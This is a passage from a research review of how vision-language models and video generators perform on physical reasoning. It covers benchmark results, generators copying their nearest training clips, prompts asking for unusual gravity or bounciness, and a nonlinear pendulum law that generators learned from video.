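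Getting the extra questions right made little difference to whether a model answered the main question correctly. GPT-4o answered the main question correctly 56.0% of the time when it passed all three perception checks and 54.4% of the time when it failed at least one. It passed all five checks for only about a fifth of the main questions it answered correctly. OpenAI's o1 had the largest gap, answering correctly 60.1% of the time when it passed both physics checks and 48.6% when it did not.

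Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach the right answer through superficial cues, but guessing would produce much the same pattern. All of these accuracies are close to or below 60% on a yes-or-no question, so many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which no check on perception can predict. The weak correlation is evidence against the idea that good perception is enough, but we can infer little from it about how the models reason when they are not guessing.

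In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models multiple-choice questions about the centre of mass, balanced levers and Newton's first law. GPT-5 scored highest on the centre of mass (70%) and levers (76%), while the lowest scores were 15% and 31%. Most category scores are multiples of about 5%, which suggests that each category had about 20 questions, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

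Models repeatedly made errors in perception and reasoning. They misread fine details, such as the small labels giving each object's mass. They also skipped reasoning steps, and some compared the masses on the left and right without checking whether the objects were on the lever.

Mak and colleagues also tested models on real centre-of-mass videos and matching simulated ones with the same physics. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 70% on the real videos to 35% on the simulated ones, and o4-mini's fell from 52.5% to 27.5%. The researchers suggest this is because the real scenes look more like the web images these models train on. Some open models showed little difference, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the simulations.

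### The strongest models of late 2026

All of these models are now old. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 family, on drawings of chain reactions. A push sets a ball rolling through a series of ramps, pits, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and the model must predict which people in the scene will be hit.

The scenes come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which determines what happens to a person in the scene. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and spikes hang over a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and the spikes hit the person, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. For both scenes, Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain of events but was wrong about what happens to the person.

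A model that gives the same answer to both scenes in a pair is right about the deciding person exactly half the time. The strongest models were right at most 75% of the time, and they got the full outcome of both scenes right in at most 40% of pairs. On the full set of 854 scenes, four Claude models were right about the deciding person only 57% to 61% of the time.

Ferrara then replaced the picture with text giving the exact coordinates of every object, but the three Claude 5.5 models in the comparison gained at most 6 points. Pointing out the step that decided the outcome also helped little. Writing out the necessary calculation with its inputs did help, and the strongest models were then right about the deciding person 80% to 92% of the time.

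This is the best evidence that perception does not explain all the failures, but it does not show which part of the reasoning fails. The final hint supplies both the method of calculation and quantities such as the ball's speed, which the picture does not show and the model would otherwise have to work out from the earlier steps. Ferrara also switched off the models' tools, so they could not write a simulation. Every scene was designed to be close to a tipping point, so these scores do not measure how often the models would misjudge an ordinary scene.

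The strongest models are far better at easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Repetition alone accounts for part of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

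Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam and DominoBench make different demands, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Ferrara's result. A typical exam question is how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, which requires almost no reasoning once the model can see the mugs. DominoBench scenes are easy to see, but the answers require a calculation. Only 16 of the exam's 544 prompts, from four families, are in its category for common sense and basic physics, which covers gravity and object permanence. The exam's overall scores therefore provide very little evidence about physical reasoning.

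Perception is probably the main obstacle when a task depends almost entirely on fine visual detail. Physical questions can require both perception and physical knowledge. *TriPhysBench* (2026) tested six models, and five did worse on questions that required measurements from the scene than on those that relied on physical knowledge. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best overall score, 0.50, but scored 17.4 points lower on the measurement questions.

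### Stated confidence

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, and Mak and colleagues all measured accuracy, not confidence. Mak and colleagues ran each test five times, and accuracy usually varied by only 1 to 3 points. This stability does not show that the models were confident on individual questions, because a model can get the same number right each time while changing many of its answers.

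The consistency scores on Humanity's First Exam show that the top five models gave at least one correct answer in every family of variants, even when they also gave wrong ones. So they did not repeat a mistake across a whole family, although they may have repeated it on a single variant.

Ferrara asked for a verdict and also for a probability that each person would die. This makes it possible to compare confidence with accuracy on scenes where a small physical change reverses the answer, but the benchmark's main scores count only the verdicts.

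Sometimes the right response is to say that the answer cannot be known. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about quantities that a video does not reveal, such as the friction of a surface, and about outcomes that the visible events leave open. "Indeterminate" is always the correct choice in the questions about open outcomes, so a model that always chose it would get full marks on them without distinguishing open outcomes from predictable ones. Measuring that ability would require matched scenes with definite answers.

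Evidence from outside physics suggests that a model's stated confidence can stay the same even when the model fails. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed 27 open and 6 proprietary models two examples of a visual task and asked each model how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. The average prediction was about 84 whether the model had answered both examples correctly, only one, or neither.

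## Predicting motion by copying the nearest training example

Kang and colleagues knew every clip from which their video generators learned motion, whereas the training data of most vision-language models is not completely known. They could therefore compare any wrong prediction with the full training set. They concluded that, outside its training range, a generator imitates the most similar training clip rather than applying a general rule, which they call case-based generalization.

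### Familiar and unfamiliar speeds

The clips show three kinds of motion in a simulated world 10 units wide. In uniform motion, a ball crosses the picture at constant speed. In a collision, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. In the third, a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. The balls in the training clips had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The out-of-range tests used smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6.0, or both.

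The generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into video through many small corrections. They had between 22 and 456 million parameters and trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Each generator continued a clip from its three opening frames. The velocity error introduced earlier is

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

where *N* is the number of balls, *T* the set of frames in which every ball is fully in view, *v* a ball's velocity in the generated clip and *v̂* its true velocity. In collisions, only the frames after the impact count. Even a perfect clip has an error of about 0.010 in uniform motion, because locating a ball from its pixels is slightly inexact.

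For clips of uniform motion, a 310-million-parameter video generator trained on 3 million clips had a velocity error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. If those errors persisted in one direction for the 2.9 seconds of generated video, the ball would end up 0.03 units from its true position inside the range and 1.2 units away outside it. In the other two kinds of motion, errors were about ten times as large outside the range as inside it.

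More data and larger models steadily reduced the error inside the training range but not outside it. The out-of-range error of a 90-million-parameter generator was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The 456-million-parameter generator did no better on uniform motion. Missing information did not explain the out-of-range error either. Also giving a generator the initial state of a collision as numbers raised that error slightly, and describing the state in words raised it much more. A pretrained component compressed the frames before the generator used them, but compressing and restoring true clips barely changed the measured speeds.

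An average error does not show how a generator fails. If every ball had moved at the nearest training speed, and the test speeds were evenly spread, the average error would have been 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones. The 0.427 average also includes balls with an unfamiliar size and a familiar speed, so it neither confirms copying nor rules it out. The researchers needed training sets designed to reveal copying.

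### Experiments that expose the copying

One set of video generators learned from clips that left out a range of speeds. When the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, a generator given a clip of a ball moving at a speed between these ranges tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of them. Nothing in the scene pushed the ball, so the change in speed broke the law of inertia.

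In another test, Kang and colleagues trained two generators on balls moving at 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower balls, at 1.0 to 2.5. The first saw only balls moving from left to right. It kept the slow balls moving right but tended to make them too fast. The second also saw mirror images of the training clips, in which balls moved left. In some of the clips it generated, a slow ball that started moving right reversed direction just after the opening frames.

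The researchers suggest that the generator had matched the slow ball to a mirrored clip. That clip cannot be the nearest in velocity, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. With the mirrored clips included, though, the training velocities run from −4.0 to −2.5 and from 2.5 to 4.0, so the slow ball falls in a gap between two groups, as in the missing-band experiment. The generator's output shifted towards familiar motion, but occasionally towards the more distant group, so "nearest" is only a rough description.

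The most systematic tests examined which of an object's two properties a generator preserves when it has not seen them together in training. Each property had two values, and the training clips contained only two of the four combinations. In one test, a generator was trained on red balls and blue squares, then given opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, it kept the colour and changed the shape to match its training clips, so the blue ball became a blue square and the red square became a red ball immediately after the opening frames.

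Size and speed also took priority over shape. To compare colour with size, the researchers trained a generator on small red balls and large blue ones. When given a large red ball or a small blue one, it changed the size and kept the colour in all 202 cases. In similar tests, colour and size both took priority over speed. The full order was colour, size, speed, then shape, and it stayed the same when the researchers replaced the component that compressed the frames.

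The pull toward training examples was weaker when the training clips covered a range of sizes and speeds instead of two extreme values. Generators then mostly preserved unfamiliar pairings of size and speed, and conflicts between colour and size changed the size only slightly. Conflicts between colour and speed still had a large effect. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, a generator made slow blue balls move much too fast. Predictions stayed accurate in a control experiment with only red balls, so the error came from the conflict between properties.

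Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how many pixels have to change. Recolouring a ball alters almost every pixel on its surface, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. They tested this with a blue ball and a red ring, because filling in a ring changes many pixels. As expected, the order no longer held, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. This is a single test, but it suggests the order depends on how these objects look and may not hold for video generators in general.

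### Clean, stable and wrong clips

The study measured error but not confidence, and it did not report how much the results varied when a generator continued the same opening frames several times. The balls in the motion tests had clean, consistent outlines, so a viewer would have seen no blur or flicker to suggest that the motion was wrong.

The failure in all 1,400 cases is better evidence of confidence than the sharp outlines are. A diffusion model starts each clip from fresh random noise, so if both shapes had been likely outputs, some clips should have kept the right one. If the model had kept the right shape in even one clip in 400 on average, the chance of seeing no such clip in 1,400 would have been only about 3%. Repeated samples from the same opening frames would therefore almost always have shown the same wrong shape, which meets this report's definition of a confident failure.

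The same inference does not extend to the other experiments, where only some of the slow balls turned round and the red ring had two possible outcomes. One clip per opening is not enough to tell whether each opening would consistently lead to its own wrong result or give different results when sampled repeatedly.

### New combinations and filled gaps

The same generators handled many unfamiliar cases well. When the missing band of speeds was narrower, they correctly continued motion at most of the middle speeds. They also improved when the researchers restored part of the band without increasing the number of clips.

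Kang and colleagues also tested collisions between two balls. They plotted the balls' initial speeds on a grid, removed one or more squares and trained on the rest. When training cases surrounded a missing square, the error inside it was close to the error on familiar collisions, even if the square was large. Errors were large for pairs of speeds beyond the outer edge of the training region.

Generators could also combine events that appeared separately in their training data. In one training set, some clips showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and others showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The generator correctly continued scenes in which both moved. Another generator, trained on collisions between balls and on a ball bouncing off a wall, correctly predicted a collision followed by a bounce.

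The larger test mentioned earlier used PHYRE, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles, with 70 combinations of objects, called templates. In each scene, a red ball and the other objects fell and collided. The researchers trained generators on 6, 30 or 60 templates, with 100,000 clips per template, and tested them on familiar templates and on the ten kept out of training. Ten people then judged whether each generated clip obeyed the laws of physics.

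| Training templates | Parameters | Implausible clips, familiar templates | Implausible clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The improvement from 67% to 10% is too large to be explained by quirks of the judges, but it does not measure accuracy. The judges went by first impressions, so they could pass a clip with a believable but wrong outcome.

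The table also doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped, because the generators with more templates also had more clips. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varied the two separately. They trained image generators from scratch on simple shapes with properties such as size, colour and position. The generators did better on new combinations of these properties when trained on many combinations with few examples of each than on few combinations with many examples of each. This supports the case for variety but doesn't settle it for motion, because the generators were trained on still images.

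The generator still showed signs of copying when trained on varied data. When Kang and colleagues left the red ball out of the training clips that showed a bounce, the ball sometimes disappeared after a collision in generated videos. They think the generator had followed similar training clips, which had no red ball at that point.

### What "outside the training range" should mean

When the missing band was wide, the generators got speeds inside it wrong, even though those speeds lie between training values. Kang and colleagues describe narrowing the gap as a transition from extrapolation to interpolation, so for them the size of the gap matters as well as its position.

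Having training cases on all sides of a gap was enough for accurate predictions of collisions, but not for the missing band of speeds. This is probably because a missing square in the collision grid removes only pairs of speeds. Each ball's speed still occurs in training, paired with a different speed for the other ball, whereas speeds in the missing band never occur at all. A wide gap in a single property may therefore be harder to fill than a large set of missing combinations, although the study did not test this directly.

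Whether a test value lies outside the training range also depends on how the property is encoded. Sethi and colleagues trained generators to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315° and tested them on the remaining angles, around 0°. The generators received the sine and cosine of each angle, which place 0° in a gap between 315° and 45°. As plain numbers, 0° and 350° would lie outside the training range. Of ten generators that differed only in their random starting point, four had average errors of at most 2° over the unseen angles, three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and three made large errors near 0°.

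So the same training data can produce one generator that fills a gap and another that does not, which is a reason for caution about studies that train each model only once and about small differences such as 0.328 versus 0.358.

Sethi and colleagues also compared their generators with a program that always drew the nearest training size. They trained the generators on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and tested them on smaller and larger ones. The generators were reliable up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. But they came closer to the requested size than the copying program at every unfamiliar radius except 1 pixel, so they had learned something about how size varies beyond the training values. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference.

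The label "out-of-distribution" is too vague on its own. A useful description of a test specifies which property changed, how far its test value is from the nearest training value, and whether the test value appeared in training in other combinations.

### Later studies on known physics

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, repeated the basic comparison with the same simulator and a small diffusion model like that of Kang and colleagues. In uniform motion, the error in the ball's position was 0.081 inside the training range and 0.705 outside it. The gap varied across four versions of the experiment, which used one or five kinds of motion and two picture sizes. The outside error ranged from 0.172 to 0.705 but was always larger than the inside error. The researchers trained each model once, and for at most a fifth as many steps as Kang and colleagues. They attribute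 the errors to imitation of the nearest training clip but did not repeat the tests that expose it.

Their own model nearly closed the gap, with errors of 0.044 and 0.046. It turns each frame into a set of coordinates, **s**. From the three opening frames it calculates a velocity, **v**, and an acceleration, **a**. A small network, *f*, then predicts only the change in acceleration, and fixed additions give the next position:

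$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + f, \qquad \mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{a}', \qquad \mathbf{s}' = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{v}'$$

For a ball at constant speed, the calculated acceleration is zero. If the network adds nothing, the ball continues at the speed it had in the opening frames, whether or not that speed occurred in training. The model's design builds in inertia, so the model does not have to learn it. When the researchers replaced these additions with a network that predicted the next step directly, the error outside the training distribution rose to 0.297. The result shows that a suitable design can prevent this failure in simple scenes, but it does not show that a generator can learn inertia from video alone.

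*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) retested two of the motion tasks with numbers in place of video. Networks based on the paper's theory of how models recover hidden quantities did better than standard networks, including transformers, the type used in most large language models. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) also reports success on unfamiliar sizes and speeds in the same simulator, but illustrates it with only four sequences.

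A model's prediction can depend on how often an example occurred in training, as well as how similar it is to the new scene. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built scenes in which objects look the same but differ in bounciness or relative mass. A model first sees a video that demonstrates the current rule. It then sees half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and predicts the next five seconds. The researchers compare its prediction with two futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. This distinguishes a bias towards the common rule from ordinary inaccuracy.

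They also propose a method that makes the pull adjustable. It gives each known rule *e* the score

$$E_e - \tau \log n_e$$

and chooses the lowest. *E*ₑ measures how badly the rule explains the demonstration, *n*ₑ is the number of times the rule occurred in training, and τ sets the weight of frequency. With τ = 1, a rule that is 16 times rarer than another has to explain the video better by about 2.8 points to win. With τ = 0, frequency has no influence. The method improved predictions under rare rules, which suggests that the demonstrations contained usable evidence.

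*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges case copying, using videos of lamps swinging from a shaking ceiling. A pendulum's length determines how fast it swings, so the researchers could infer a length from the motion in each generated clip. The training lamps had lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Two models trained from scratch produced motion that matched a length outside the training range, and on the correct side of it, in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. When shown three hanging objects, both models merged them into one in the centre of the picture, the layout of every training clip.

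Wan, a generator pretrained on other video and adapted to the same clips, went beyond the range in all 36 cases. But its error on familiar kinds of clip was about twice that of the two models trained from scratch, so a low error there did not show that a model would extrapolate. Pretraining does not always help. When Kang and colleagues adapted another pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, to uniform motion, its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, both higher than those of their 90-million-parameter generator trained from scratch.

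## Video generators asked for unusual gravity, bounce or friction

A thrown ball in a generated video can follow a smooth arc and still fall at the wrong rate. Any constant downward acceleration produces a parabola, so a ball accelerating at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) can look as natural as one at Earth's 9.8, especially if nothing in the picture gives the scale. Finding the error requires both a user's request for a particular value and a measurement of the ball's acceleration in the clip.

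Users can ask large pretrained generators for unusual gravity, bounce or friction because these models take a text prompt along with an opening picture. Researchers usually cannot search the models' training data for a copied clip, as Kang and colleagues could with their own generators, but they can measure the motion in the generated videos.

### Measuring physics in pixels

A tracking program first finds the centre of the object in every frame. For a thrown ball, the height at time *t* should follow

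$$y(t) = y_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

A second program finds the starting height *y*₀, starting speed *v*₀ and gravity *g* that bring this curve closest to the tracked heights, and this *g* is the recovered value. Other laws can be used the same way. A dropped ball rebounds to *e*² times its starting height, where *e* is the coefficient of restitution, or bounciness, so *e* can be calculated from the two heights.

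The last step discards clips that the law fits badly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, kept a clip only if the fitted curve explained at least 80% of the variation in the tracked motion. They also ran the procedure on simulator videos with known values, and the average error for familiar values was 0.3%. A good fit means the object's motion followed a law of the right form, but the value in that law may still be wrong.

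### Requested values and random seeds

Khanbayov and Kurban built five plain simulated scenes with six adjustable parameters: gravity, the frequency and damping of a pendulum, the bounciness of a ball, the stiffness of a spring and the friction of a slope. Each parameter had familiar and rare values. For gravity, the familiar values ran from 5 to 15 m/s², and the rare ones were 1.6, 3, 20 and 25.

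They tested three open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, without retraining them. They gave each one an opening frame and a prompt that named the condition, such as the Moon or Jupiter. They repeated every request with at least five random seeds, the numbers that set the noise a diffusion model starts from.

Earlier work suggested two ways in which a generator might fail on rare values. Let θ be the requested value and θ̂ the recovered one. The generator might drift back towards a single default, θ₀, such as Earth's gravity:

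$$\hat\theta = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

Or it might stick at the nearest familiar value, θ_edge, much as the generators trained from scratch copied their nearest training clips:

$$\hat\theta = \min(\theta, \theta_{\text{edge}})$$

Suppose a user asks for gravity of 25 m/s², the default is 9.8, α is 0.2 and the familiar range ends at 15. The first formula gives 12.8 and the second gives 15. If the user asks for 20 instead, the first falls to 11.8 and the second stays at 15.

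Neither formula fitted the results. If a generator followed its instructions exactly, recovered gravity would rise in step with requested gravity, giving a slope of 1. The measured slopes over the familiar values were −0.02 for LTX-Video, 0.07 for CogVideoX and −0.03 for DynamiCrafter. LTX-Video usually left the ball hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt asked for extremely strong gravity. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter produced clean falls at the wrong rate, but they may have responded weakly to the request, since their margins of error include slopes of up to about 0.3 and 0.5 respectively.

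In CogVideoX, the seed determined the rate. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² for every familiar request from 5 to 15, and another gave about 7.1. Both formulas make the result depend on the request alone, so neither can describe this pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban describe it with a default *c* that depends on the seed *z*, plus a little noise:

$$\hat\theta = c(z) + \varepsilon$$

They report the same kind of failure in DynamiCrafter. Averaging over seeds would hide it, as these rounded values for the two CogVideoX seeds show.

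| Requested gravity (m/s²) | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 9.25 |
| 9.8 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 9.25 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 9.25 |

Neither seed produces gravity near the average of 9.25, although that average suggests a generator that returns to roughly Earth's gravity with some noise. When the request is 9.8, the first seed is 16% too high and the second 28% too low, but their average is only 6% too low. A table must list the seeds separately to distinguish fixed wrong values from random scatter.

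The researchers calculated what share of the variation in recovered values came from the seed. They could do this for eight combinations of model and parameter, and the share clearly supported their explanation in five. It was 0.92 for CogVideoX's gravity but only 0.34 for DynamiCrafter's. LTX-Video's share for gravity was 0.995, but that model rarely produced a fall. The best evidence that different seeds give markedly different physics therefore comes from a single result, CogVideoX's gravity.

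The formal test that rejected both original formulas adds little to this, because a formula had to predict variation in the results to pass. A generator that always returned to the same default would also fail, since a constant predicts no variation.

Bounciness looks much more like a single default. Whatever the request, CogVideoX's trackable clips had a restitution of 0.97 to 1.00 and DynamiCrafter's had 0.99 to 1.00, apart from one failed fit. A ball with a restitution of 0.2 should rebound to 4% of its starting height, but these balls rebounded almost to their starting height.

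If a user resampled a gravity prompt with a few new seeds, the clips would show conflicting rates of fall, which would warn the user of a problem. Resampling a bounciness prompt would give the same wrong result each time, so this is a confident failure, though only a small number of clips support that conclusion.

Many clips contained no motion that the program could fit. The table gives the share of trackable clips for familiar values of the three measurable parameters.

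| Generator | Gravity | Slope friction | Bounciness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| CogVideoX | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| DynamiCrafter | 64% | 80% | 25% |

The other three parameters yielded no results because the clips were too short. DynamiCrafter makes only 16 frames, less than one full swing of the pendulum. The scenes were also plain drawings, unlike most footage in the training data, and the generators were small and already old in 2026. The tight clusters are some evidence that the models were not merely failing to draw the scenes, since random failures should have scattered the recovered values. The wording of the prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because when DynamiCrafter also received a later frame showing how far the ball should have fallen, every trackable clip still had gravity close to zero.

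The researchers also asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to rate the plausibility of 630 clips from 1 to 5. Its ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well a physical law fitted the motion. For example, it gave a 5 to a clip that dissolved into noise and a 1 to a clip of a clean fall.

### Objects that fall too slowly

Generators also get gravity wrong when the prompt asks for nothing unusual. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) rendered balls at known heights of 0.5 to 4 metres and had six generators continue 75 scenes. A ball that takes time *t* to fall a height *h* from rest has an acceleration of 2*h*/*t*². The generators' average accelerations ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², close to the Moon's 1.6, and Google's Veo 3 had the highest.

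A low figure could be an error of scale, because a video doesn't specify real distances or times. If a ball appears to fall 1 metre from rest in 1 second, its acceleration is 2 m/s². But if the clip is in half-speed slow motion, the real fall took half a second and the acceleration was 8 m/s². The researchers therefore sped up each model's clips by a single factor. This brought the averages close to 9.8 m/s² or above it, but individual clips still varied widely, with Veo 3's ranging from 1.3 to 29.1 m/s².

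Their second test removes the scale altogether. Two balls drop together from different heights, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Since each height equals ½*gt*², dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

Comparing two balls falling in the same clip cancels out gravity and any error in the length of a metre or a second. The balls should cover equal distances in equal times. In Veo 3's clips, the upper ball took on average 6.7 frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance. In clips from Wan 5B, an open generator, it took on average 4.2 frames less. Slow motion affects both balls equally, so it cannot explain these differences, though it could still explain part of the low average gravity.

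Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the idea to eight kinds of motion and newer generators, starting from photographs of real experiments. In the friction test, two blocks of different mass slide down equal ramps and should arrive together. If *a* and *b* are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}$$

Google's Gemini Omni scored 0.85 on friction, which corresponds to one block taking about a third longer than the other. Wan2.2-14B had the best average over all eight kinds of motion, 0.419, ahead of Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. All six generators scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

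The low averages partly reflect the momentum test, which checks only whether the correct one of two blocks slides farther. No generator scored above 0.074 on it, though guessing would be right about half the time. The videos therefore probably have a more basic fault than the wrong order, such as blocks that never move.

### Training generators on falling objects

A little training corrects much of the slow falling. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for Wan 5B on 100 clips of single falling balls. Average gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The average timing difference between two balls fell from 4.2 frames to about 1, although the training clips never showed two balls. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator already had usable knowledge of falling but underused it. All the training clips had Earth's gravity, so the experiment does not test whether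 the model can produce another value on request.

The same limit applies to Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, who trained the generator OpenSora on falls, throws and slides along ramps. Under constant forces, an object's velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0$$

The generator was rewarded for clips that came close to this. With that reward alone, it learned to make objects disappear, because an object that vanishes has no changing velocity. Adding a second reward for keeping the object's appearance fixed this.

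The researchers then tested higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction, all outside the trained range. The rewards reduced the velocity error on these cases from 0.423 to 0.382 and the acceleration error by 16%. The velocity error was still 45% larger than the 0.263 on familiar cases. Gravity was 9.81 m/s² throughout, and any constant acceleration satisfies the first reward, even if its value is wrong.

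### Newer generators and harder requests

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how recent models handle such requests. They simulated 20 everyday interactions, such as a sliding book that tips a can onto a shelf, and changed gravity, friction or starting speed one at a time. They gave ten generators the opening frame and a prompt stating the values. To estimate the gravity in a generated clip, a program reran the scene in the simulator with many gravity values and chose the one that best reproduced the clip's motion.

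On correct videos, this method had a median gravity error of 3.6%. Among the generators, MiniMax-H3 had the lowest errors on gravity (73.5%) and friction (68.7%). These figures come from the best-measured clips in each scene, so unclear footage is unlikely to explain them. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3 produced a clip that matched 11.8 m/s². Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

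The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, for example, only the faster book tips the can. With detailed prompts, the best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, got both outcomes right in 42% of the judgeable cases, while MiniMax-H3 did so in 19%. Guessing each outcome independently would get both right 25% of the time. The 42% overstates the model's ability, because some of the detailed prompts described the outcome. No model exceeded 12% with prompts that left the outcome out.

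A generated video can show the correct outcome and still get the physics wrong. Of the 2,385 results that the team scored for outcome and gravity, 929 had the correct outcome but a large error in gravity. The team used only one seed, so the study cannot show whether a generator would repeat the same error in further samples.

Training helped here too, this time on many values of gravity, friction and speed. Li and colleagues trained a smaller Wan model on 16 of the interactions and tested it on the other four. Its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, and its speed error from 93% to between 13% and 16%. The four test interactions had no new objects or ranges of values, but the large drop in speed error suggests that models fail to follow stated numbers partly because of their training data.

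Performance also depends heavily on the kind of physics. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. Each model generated four clips per task, for a total of 1,280. A clip earns up to 15 points for showing the required objects and events consistently, and up to 85 for measured physics. The physics points count only if the clip is consistent enough. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9.

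All eight models scored 93 to 99 on connected vessels, a task that requires only a stable final arrangement, with the liquid at the same level in each vessel. Seedance scored 96 on the reflection of light. Free fall requires the distance fallen to grow with the square of the time, and the average score on that task was 26.6. At least 12 of those points came from the consistency check, which every clip passed. No model earned any physics points for ice that melts with a stone inside it. The scoring method gave correct simulated videos an average of 97.5.

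*Apple-π* (2026) tests both a model's prediction and the steps that lead to it. Each of its 400 mechanics scenes has an opening frame with the masses, speeds and angles written next to the objects. A model has to reproduce these labels, pick out the objects, choose the right formula, show where the objects will be at a later time and generate the motion. Seedance 2.0, the best video generator, averaged 0.473 out of 1 but scored only 0.315 on the motion. The image generator GPT Image 2 averaged 0.704 and scored 0.406 on the motion, though it drew separate still frames instead of a video.

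Some scenes combine laws. For example, a ramp launches an object into the air, and the object's speed at the end of the ramp determines its flight. The table compares average scores on these scenes with those on single-law scenes, and scores on simulated scenes with those on real ones.

| Model | Combined laws | Inertia | Momentum | Gravity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.618 | 0.742 | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.740 |
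| Seedance 2.0 | 0.389 | 0.495 | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.459 | 0.487 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.387 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.394 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.235 | 0.420 | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.270 | 0.356 |

Most models scored lower when the result of one law fed into another, but VBVR-Wan2.2 scored higher on combined laws than on gravity or momentum alone. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has trouble carrying a speed from one stage to the next, because a scene with two laws also gives it two chances to make a mistake. All 11 models scored lower on real scenes.

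### A nonlinear law learned from video

The strongest result in favour of the generators comes from the swinging lamps described earlier. Li and colleagues adapted six pretrained generators to 5,206 of those simulated videos, and nothing in the training objective stated a law of motion. The researchers then looked for a subtle effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians, and *T*ₙ the period of a very small swing, the period is

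$$T = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \dots\right)$$

A pendulum's period grows by 7.1% as its amplitude increases from 10° to 60°. A generator that had learned only the law for small swings would keep the period constant. The training data contained little evidence of this growth, because only 1% of training windows included swings beyond 45°, and the correction to the small-swing law made up 0.74% of the squared displacement.

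After seeing two seconds of a swing, five of the six generators reproduced the longer period on releases they had not trained on. To test whether the generators were copying the rhythm of the opening footage, the researchers replaced it with a false swing that ended in the same frame but whose period did not depend on its width. Most of the effect remained, so the generators were not simply continuing that rhythm.

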